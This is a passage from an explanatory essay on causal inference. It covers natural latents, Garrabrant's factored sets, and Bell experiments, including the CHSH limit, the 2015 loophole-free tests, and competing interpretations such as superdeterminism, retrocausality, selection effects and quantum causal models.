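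Wentworth and Lorell suggest a way to build latent variables that makes the example less damaging. Alice uses the message but, with a tiny probability, replaces it with noise. Bob uses noise but, with a tiny probability, replaces it with the message. Alice and Bob still disagree about which values are likely, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what each value would imply about the data. Wentworth and Lorell later proved a general limit on the disagreement for variables built this way, although the limit is weak when there are many parts.

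The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob divide the data into the same two parts. If Alice compares the first 1,000 flips with the next 1,000 and Bob compares odd-numbered flips with even-numbered ones, the theorem doesn't directly apply. For a coin with a fixed bias, though, both divisions lead to the same variable.

### Looking for natural latents in data

Wentworth and Lorell point out that children learn words from a few examples and that different neural networks develop similar internal representations. These facts suggest that different minds often form similar concepts, but not that the concepts satisfy mediation and redundancy. A direct test would have to measure the error in each of those two conditions.

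*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, the post with the flawed proof, proposes searching a dataset for three variables such that any two are independent given the third. In the example of the coin and two long runs, the runs are independent given the coin, and the coin is nearly independent of either run given the other, because one long run is enough to tell which coin it is. Such a search would have all the difficulties of testing conditional independence.

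Engineers already use related ideas for compression. *Lossy Common Information in a Learnable Gray-Wyner Network* (De Andrade, Harell and Bajić, 2026) describes a three-channel system trained to separate the information that several computer vision tasks share from the information that only one task needs. This shows that a program can learn such a separation, but the system wasn't designed to test whether different networks find the same variable.

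A variable that satisfies both conditions still might not be a separate thing in the world. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes the statistician Brian Everitt, who in 1984 criticised researchers for naming the latent variables in their models and then treating them as real. Everitt argued that "verbal ability", if defined as whatever certain tests have in common, is just shorthand for the correlations between the tests. An exact natural latent fits this description, because it is a function of the observed data. A natural latent also need not be a cause. If a clerk copies a message perfectly, the message is a natural latent over the original and the copy, but we can't tell from the two conditions which came first.

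### Factored sets

Scott Garrabrant's *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) tries to infer what came first without choosing the variables beforehand. Garrabrant starts with a set of possible outcomes. A variable is any way of dividing the outcomes into groups, so a variable that someone constructs has the same status as one that someone measured. A *factorisation* of the set is a collection of variables, called factors, whose values can be combined freely, with every combination picking out exactly one outcome. (This is different from factorising a probability.)

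For the clerk who miscopies 10% of yes-or-no messages, the four outcomes are the combinations of original and copy. A third variable, "match", records whether the original and the copy agree. Any two of these three variables form a factorisation, because they determine the remaining one. The only other factorisation has a single factor with four values.

The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Garrabrant proves that the histories of two variables share no factors exactly when the variables are independent under every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. One variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's. If the factors are original and match, the copy's history contains both, so the original comes before the copy.

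Independence in the data can reveal this order. Suppose 60% of the original messages are "yes". The clerk makes the same proportion of mistakes with both messages, so original and match are independent. Copy and match are not, because a copy that reads "yes" is correct 93% of the time and one that reads "no" is correct 86% of the time. If independent variables have separate histories, the rest follows:

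1. Original and match have no factors in common.
2. Copy and match together determine the original, so every factor in the original's history belongs to the history of the copy or of match. It can't belong to match's, so it belongs to the copy's.
3. By the same argument, every factor in match's history belongs to the copy's.
4. The copy's history therefore contains all of the original's and something more, so the original came first.

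The PC algorithm could not orient an arrow between the original and the copy. The extra information comes from the constructed variable, match, much as it comes from the prediction errors in DirectLiNGAM.

The inference relies on an assumption much like faithfulness, and it can fail in the same way. If exactly half the original messages were "yes", match would be independent of both the copy and the original, which would imply that each came before the other. If the clerk misread "yes" more often than "no", match would be independent of neither, and there would be no independence from which to infer an order. Garrabrant's theory also covers only finite sets, and the number of ways to divide a set into groups grows very quickly with its size. Ten outcomes allow 115,975 variables, so searching them all for independences would be impractical for most real data.

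Wentworth and Lorell show that if two people agree on how to divide the data into parts, any natural latents they find will be equivalent. Garrabrant does not require this agreement and can sometimes recover an order in time, but only by assuming that independences in the data reflect separate histories.

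## When no common cause restores independence: Bell experiments

If someone flips an unknown coin in two long runs, the runs are correlated but become independent once we know which coin it was. Some pairs of particles also give correlated results, but no variable in their shared past can make those results independent unless one measurement influences the other or the choice of measurements depends on that past. The physicist John Bell proved in 1964 that quantum mechanics predicts such pairs, and experiments have confirmed the prediction.

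In a Bell experiment, a source sends one particle of each pair to Alice and the other to Bob, in distant laboratories. Alice chooses a setting x, which is 0 or 1, and gets a result A, which is +1 or −1. Bob chooses y and gets B in the same way. For electrons, the setting can be the axis along which the detector measures spin, which always comes out as one of two values. The particles are *entangled*, meaning quantum mechanics gives a complete state for the pair but not for either particle alone. Alice and Bob choose and measure so quickly that light from one laboratory can't reach the other in time to affect the result.

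### Factorisability and the limit of 2

Let λ stand for everything in the particles' shared past that could affect the results, whether or not anyone can observe it. Bell's condition, called *factorisability*, is

P(A, B | x, y, λ) = P(A | x, λ) P(B | y, λ).

Given λ and the settings, neither result helps predict the other, and neither depends on the distant setting. This corresponds to the graph x → A ← λ → B ← y. The condition allows λ to be arbitrarily complicated and the results to be random even when λ is known.

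Let E(x, y) be the average of A × B for a pair of settings. It is 1 if the results always agree and −1 if they always differ. Bell experiments usually report the combination

S = E(0, 0) + E(0, 1) + E(1, 0) − E(1, 1).

Catani, van der Schaaf and Barbosa (2026), in *Bell's go theorem*, give a short proof that factorisability limits S to 2.

1. Fix λ. Let a₀ and a₁ be Alice's average results for her two settings, and b₀ and b₁ Bob's. All four lie between −1 and 1. By factorisability, the average of A × B is the product of the separate averages.
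2. For this λ, the combination is therefore a₀b₀ + a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ − a₁b₁ = a₀(b₀ + b₁) + a₁(b₀ − b₁).
3. Its size is at most |b₀ + b₁| + |b₀ − b₁|, which is twice the larger of |b₀| and |b₁|, and so at most 2.
4. If the settings are independent of λ, then S is the average of this quantity over λ, with the same weights P(λ) for every pair of settings. An average of numbers between −2 and 2 can't exceed 2.

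This limit is the *CHSH inequality*, which John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt published in 1969. It is equivalent to a limit on how often Alice and Bob can win a game. They win a round if their results agree, except when both settings are 1, when they win if the results differ. They can agree beforehand on a list of answers to every setting. If a list wins for the three pairs of settings that require agreement, all four of its answers are the same, so it loses for the fourth pair. With random settings, no list wins more than 75% of the time, and choosing among lists at random can't improve on that.

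Entangled electrons do better. Suppose Alice measures along one of two perpendicular axes and Bob along one of two others, each turned 45 degrees from hers. With a suitable entangled state, they win 85.4% of rounds at every combination of settings. Each E then has magnitude 0.707, and S is 2√2, or about 2.83, the highest value quantum mechanics allows. Each person's results are still +1 half the time whatever the other does, so they can't use the particles to send a message.

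### The experiments of 2015

Experiments had exceeded the limit for decades, but each left at least one loophole. If the laboratories were too close together or the measurements too slow, a light-speed signal could have carried one side's setting to the other. If the detectors missed many particles, the detected pairs might have been an unrepresentative sample. In 2015, three teams each closed both loopholes in a single experiment.

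Bas Hensen and colleagues at Delft University of Technology ran a Bell test on single electrons in two diamonds 1.3 kilometres apart. Each electron emitted a photon entangled with it, and the two photons met at a station in between. A particular joint detection there showed that the distant electrons had become entangled. The researchers counted every trial that followed such a detection, so missed particles couldn't bias the sample. Light takes about 4.3 microseconds to travel between the laboratories, and generating a random setting and completing the measurement in each laboratory took less time than that.

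Successful signals were rare, so the team collected only 245 trials. They won 196 of them, or 80%, and found S = 2.42 with a standard error of 0.20. A model that satisfied Bell's assumptions would win that often with probability at most 0.039. That is modest evidence by itself, but two other teams, in Vienna and Boulder, Colorado, tested far more pairs, using entangled photons and detectors that caught about three-quarters of them. Both teams used a related inequality that counts a missed photon as a result instead of discarding the pair. In Vienna, the detectors were 58 metres apart and the corresponding probability was about 4 in 10³¹. In Boulder, they were about 185 metres apart and the probability was about 2 in 10 million.

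### Which assumption to give up

The proof assumes that the shared past screens off one result from the other, that neither side influences the other, and that the settings are independent of λ. It also assumes that each measurement has a single result, which the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics denies. Popular accounts often say that the experiments refute "local realism". Wood and Spekkens (2014), in *The lesson of causal discovery algorithms for quantum correlations*, object that nobody has made clear what realism means here. If it means only that an external world exists, giving it up can't save locality, because locality is a claim about how things in the world influence one another.

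The de Broglie–Bohm theory gives up the assumption that neither side influences the other. In this theory, particles always have definite positions, and a wave guides them. If Alice measures first, her setting affects Bob's result, however far away he is. Relativity doesn't define which of two distant events comes first, so the theory needs a preferred frame of rest that no experiment can detect. The philosopher Tim Maudlin also argues for a direct causal connection between the two sides, despite relativity.

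Settings could depend on λ in two ways. The first is *superdeterminism*, in which something in the past influences both the particles and the devices or people that choose the settings. The physicists Gerard 't Hooft, Sabine Hossenfelder and Tim Palmer have defended versions of this view. One objection is that researchers rely on the same kind of independence in every randomised trial, where they assume that a coin toss is unrelated to how ill the patients are. Defenders reply that the dependence could matter for quantum particles without undermining medical trials, but they then have to explain why it appears in quantum experiments and not in the trials.

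Under *retrocausality*, Alice and Bob choose freely, and their choices affect the particles' earlier state. The philosopher Huw Price and the physicist Ken Wharton have long explored this idea, which avoids faster-than-light influence but requires causes that come after their effects.

The remaining option is to limit Reichenbach's principle by denying that a common cause must screen off its effects. The philosophers Harvey Brown and Christopher Timpson, for example, think that the correlation may come directly from a relation between the two particles that doesn't reduce to properties of each. The relation arises locally, when the pair is prepared. This option can preserve relativity and free choice of settings, but its supporters have to say when a correlation still needs a common cause that screens it off.

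The entangled state can't be the common cause of the correlated results, because experimenters prepare the same state in every run. As Wood and Spekkens point out, something that never varies can't produce a correlation between things that vary.

Beck (2026), in *Bell's theorem*, gives a less drastic reason for the failure of factorisability. Measuring one particle's spin along two axes in turn produces correlations as strong as those of an entangled pair. Beck argues that we can infer from Alice's result what Bob would have found along her axis, so a Bell experiment merely reconstructs the experiment on one particle. However, the first measurement on a single particle can physically change the second result, and Alice and Bob work far apart to exclude that kind of influence. Beck accepts that the argument doesn't identify the local hidden variables that would reproduce the quantum results.

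### The same independences on both sides of the limit

Wood and Spekkens asked what a causal discovery program would make of these data. They compared two experiments on the same entangled state. In one, Alice and Bob choose between the same two perpendicular axes, and a shared list of answers can reproduce all the results. In the other, Bob's axes are turned by 45 degrees, and S exceeds 2. Both experiments have the same independences:

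- x ⟂ y, because Alice and Bob choose separately.
- A ⟂ y | x, because Bob's setting doesn't affect Alice's results.
- B ⟂ x | y, for the same reason in the other direction.

(With a perfectly balanced state, each result would also be independent of its own setting, like the heater that seemed unrelated to either of its switches. Wood and Spekkens avoid this by making the state slightly unbalanced.)

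A program that uses only independences must give the same answer for both experiments. If it allows for hidden common causes, it returns Bell's graph, x → A ← λ → B ← y. That graph could explain the first experiment, but it can't explain the second, whatever probabilities are attached to its arrows. More data wouldn't correct the error, because the program ignores the strength of the correlations, which is what distinguishes the two experiments.

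Other classical graphs can produce an S of 2.83, but Wood and Spekkens proved that all of them violate faithfulness. Their proof uses the rules for deriving one independence from others.

1. By contraction, x ⟂ y and B ⟂ x | y imply that x is independent of y and B together. Decomposition then gives x ⟂ B. By the same argument, y ⟂ A.
2. Under faithfulness, there can therefore be no arrow and no hidden common cause between x and y, between x and B, or between y and A.
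3. An arrow from A to B would connect x with B through A, and an arrow from B to A would connect y with A. So neither exists, and only a hidden common cause can explain why A and B are correlated.
4. An arrow from A to x would connect x with B through that common cause, so it is excluded too, and so is one from B to y. What remains is Bell's graph, except that a setting and its own result may also share a hidden cause. All such graphs imply that S is at most 2.

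A model in which Alice's setting influences Bob's result can reproduce the violation. In each run λ is the result of a fair coin flip, +1 or −1, and Alice's result is λ. Bob's result is also λ, but reversed when both settings are 1, and then reversed again at random 14.6% of the time. This model wins 85.4% of rounds at every combination of settings, as entangled electrons do. Bob can't detect the influence, because reversing a fair coin leaves it fair. But suppose λ were +1 in 60% of runs. With his setting at 1, Bob would get +1 in 57% of runs if Alice chose 0 and in 43% if she chose 1. With enough pairs, Alice could send Bob a message faster than light.

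Superdeterministic and retrocausal models need the same kind of adjustment. If Alice's setting affects λ, and λ affects Bob's result, her setting and his result should be associated unless the parameters take special values. Wood and Spekkens don't cover retrocausal models that contain causal loops.

How serious this fine-tuning is depends on how much one trusts faithfulness. A thermostat also hides the weather's influence on a room's temperature, even though that influence exists. Wood and Spekkens discuss Antony Valentini's version of the de Broglie–Bohm theory, in which a physical process hides the influence. Particles settle over time into an equilibrium in which signalling is impossible, much as a gas settles to a uniform temperature. The process would never be quite complete, so the theory predicts that slight deviations from equilibrium could in principle carry signals faster than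 light. This physical explanation makes the fine-tuning less objectionable, but many physicists find the prediction unwelcome. Switching off the heating reveals the weather's influence, whereas no experiment has yet exposed a hidden influence between the two sides of a Bell experiment.

### Graphs that imply inequalities

Hidden variables in a graph can limit the observed data in ways that independences don't capture. Suppose three variables have no arrows between them, but each pair has its own hidden common cause. The graph implies no independence among the three, so a test of independences could never reject it. But Wood and Spekkens note that this graph can't make all three variables agree almost perfectly. A single common cause of all three can, as when the result of one coin flip is written on three cards.

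Pearl found a limit of this kind that applies to drug trials in which some patients don't follow their assignment. Assignment affects whether a patient takes the drug, taking it affects recovery, and a hidden factor such as general health affects both taking the drug and recovery. The graph assumes that assignment has no other effect on recovery. Consider two groups of patients:

- those who would take the drug and recover if assigned to it;
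- those who would take the drug anyway and fail to recover if assigned to the control group.

Nobody can belong to both groups, because the result of taking the drug doesn't depend on the assignment. The two proportions therefore can't add up to more than 100%, a constraint called the *instrumental inequality*. Suppose that 80% of patients assigned to the drug take it and recover, while 30% of the control group take it and don't recover. The total is 110%, so something in the graph is wrong. Perhaps patients who know their assignment behave differently in some other way. The inequality can expose a bad assumption even though the graph implies no independence among the three observed variables.

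A violation rules out only the graph with classical hidden variables, so one can either allow quantum hidden variables or change the graph. *Spurious quantum correlations* (Khanna, Pusey and Colbeck, 2026) studies a graph with four observed variables and two hidden common causes. If the hidden causes are entangled particles, the data can violate an inequality that classical hidden causes must obey. But adding one arrow to the graph gives a classical explanation of the same data, with no fine-tuning and no faster-than-light influence. Someone who saw the violation could therefore mistake a missing arrow for a quantum effect. Bell's own experiment doesn't have this ambiguity, since Wood and Spekkens ruled out every alternative graph that satisfies faithfulness.

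### Price's proposal that selection creates the correlation

Selecting cases can make independent variables correlated, as it did with smoking and birth defects among low-weight babies. Price argues in *Retrieving the Baby* (2026) that Bell correlations arise in a similar way and therefore don't need a common cause that screens them off.

Price begins with a model without quantum physics. Alice and Bob each choose a setting, toss a coin for the result, and send both to Charlie. Charlie keeps each run with the probability that quantum mechanics would give that pair of results at those settings. He keeps a quarter of the runs, and among these S is 2.83. The coins are independent and nothing passes between Alice and Bob. Charlie's decision to keep a run is a collider, because it depends on both settings and both results.

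Selection of this kind can mislead physicists. Wang and colleagues reported breaking a Bell inequality without entanglement, in an experiment that counted only runs in which four detectors fired together. Wharton and Price (2025), in *Bell Inequality Violations Without Entanglement?*, simulated the same equipment with classical light waves and got essentially the same pattern. In their simulation, the two detectors on either side fired together in about 21% of runs regardless of the settings, but all four fired together in at most 4.6%. The analysis discarded the rest, and the settings affected which runs remained.

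The next step towards ordinary Bell experiments is the arrangement used in the Delft experiment, where two sources each produce an entangled pair. One particle from each pair goes to a central station for a joint measurement, and the other two go to Alice and Bob. The joint measurement has four possible results, each with probability 25%. Over all runs, Alice's and Bob's results are uncorrelated. Their correlations exceed Bell's limit only among runs with the same central result, so they come from selecting runs by that result.

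Price argues that preparing the entangled pair is itself a selection, even though physicists discard no results in an ordinary experiment with one source. They can prepare any of four standard entangled states, and if a machine chose among these at random with equal probability, the results would be uncorrelated overall. Always preparing the same state selects one correlated quarter of that larger set of results, although the other three quarters are never produced.

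This step depends on treating the four states as equally likely, since otherwise some correlation would remain in the larger set. Price defends this assumption with his *Time-Symmetry Conjecture*. The fundamental laws, including quantum mechanics, seem to be the same in both directions of time. On a standard view, we control how experiments begin and not how they end only because the early universe was in a very unusual, highly ordered state. Price argues that without that condition, the starting states would be equally likely, as the central station's results are. In *Bell Correlations and Selection Bias*, a follow-up revised in October, Price (2026) suggests that one could also simply postulate the equal probabilities.

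Wharton and Price themselves raise a strong objection, which is that correlations like Charlie's are *counterfactually fragile*. If Alice had chosen the other setting in a run that Charlie kept, Bob's coin would have landed the same way, and Charlie might have discarded the run. In an ordinary Bell experiment, the run counts whichever setting Alice chooses. The same was true in Delft, where the central station's signal couldn't have depended on the settings because they were chosen too late for light to reach the station in time. Price accepts that, with the past held fixed in the usual way, the starting state isn't a collider. It becomes one only in an imagined regime without the ordered early universe, or if later choices can influence earlier states.

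Price's criterion for a selection effect is also easy to meet, since it requires only that a correlation be present in the selected cases and absent from some larger set. Price describes a factory that makes either ordinary coins or coins with the same face on both sides, with the type chosen at random for each shift. Alice and Bob look at opposite faces of each coin. Their records are uncorrelated overall but correlated within any shift, so choosing a shift counts as selection. Price uses the example to show that selection can occur alongside an ordinary common cause, in this case the factory. But such coins could never give a value of S above 2. Selection describes them as well as it describes entangled particles, so it can't explain the difference between the two.

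Price takes the quantum predictions for all four starting states as given, and says that any account of quantum mechanics has to explain them. He also grants that the proposal is compatible with the de Broglie–Bohm theory, though it removes one motive for accepting that theory. He claims that factorisability can fail without any influence faster than light, and that Bell was therefore wrong to treat it as a consequence of locality. This claim depends on whether a selection from cases that never happened explains a correlation in the cases that did, and the coin factory example gives reason to doubt that it does.

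### Common causes without values

*Quantum causal models* keep Bell's graph and change the meaning of the hidden common cause. A classical common cause has a value in each run, and the causal Markov condition makes A and B independent given that value and the settings. Averaging over the values gives

P(A, B | x, y) = Σ_λ P(λ) P(A | x, λ) P(B | y, λ).

In a quantum causal model, the hidden cause is a quantum system with a state ρ, and one part of it goes to each side. The formula becomes

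P(A, B | x, y) = tr[ρ (M ⊗ N)].

Here M is the operator for Alice's result and depends only on A and x. N is the operator for Bob's result and depends only on B and y. The symbol ⊗ combines them into one operator on the pair, and tr (the trace) turns the product into a probability. There is no longer a value of λ to hold fixed that would make the results independent. The arrows instead determine which part of the system each measurement can act on.

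d-separation still works for the observed variables, as Khanna and colleagues explain. If the graph separates two of them given others, they are independent in every quantum model on that graph. Bob's result is therefore independent of Alice's setting for every choice of ρ, M and N, with no fine-tuning. For Bell's graph, the highest possible S depends on what one allows the common cause to be.

| What the model must satisfy | Highest S |
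|---|---|
| A classical common cause | 2 |
| A quantum common cause | 2.83 |
| Only the independences that the graph implies | 4 |

Wood and Spekkens thought this approach promising but unfinished. They interpret probabilities as degrees of belief, so replacing the classical formula changes the rules of reasoning as well as the physics. Anyone proposing a new formula must show that it explains the correlation instead of just restating the quantum prediction. Some physicists go further and drop the assumption that events have a definite causal order. *Indefinite Quantum Causality* (Costa, Rubino and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research. In the standard example, the *quantum switch*, one quantum system controls the order of two operations on another, and the controlling system can be in a state that makes this order indefinite.

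### Keeping locality by changing realism

Catani and colleagues keep Bell's assumptions about causes and change what λ is. They start from the philosopher Arthur Fine's proof that results are factorisable exactly when one joint probability distribution covers the answers to all four measurements. A classical λ can therefore always be a complete list of answers, like the one in the game. But Alice and Bob can each measure along only one axis per run, so no experiment could record the whole list.

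They replace the list with smaller units called *records*. Some records belong to a single pair of settings. Others link two pairs that share a measurement, such as the two in which Alice uses setting 0, and ensure that her answer is the same in both. No record covers all four measurements. Given the record for a run, each result depends only on the local setting and the two results are independent, which is factorisability with a record in place of λ.

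The proof of Bell's limit then fails at its first step, which takes a₀, a₁, b₀ and b₁ from the same λ, because no record contains all four. The last step fails too, because a single set of weights no longer covers all four pairs of settings. Within each pair, the probabilities are ordinary and add up to 1. If two pairs share records with a total probability of s, the usual rule for combining them gives 1 + 1 − s, which exceeds 1 unless the pairs share all their records, as they do when every record lists all four values. Catani and colleagues accept that ordinary probability fails across measurements that nobody can perform together, because no experiment could check it there. The mathematics comes from a kind of geometry in which a region can be non-empty without containing any points.

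Their models reproduce the quantum results that give S = 2.83 without needing a hidden influence between the two sides. However, models of the same kind can give any value up to 4, so keeping locality in this way doesn't explain why S doesn't exceed 2.83 in nature. The models also assume that neither side can signal to the other, which follows from Bell's version of factorisability. Catani and colleagues hope to derive this assumption from a rule for combining separate systems, but they don't yet have that rule. They also report the objection that the approach would be of little interest if it couldn't reproduce all of quantum theory, and they say that the three quantum examples they have worked out in detail don't answer it.
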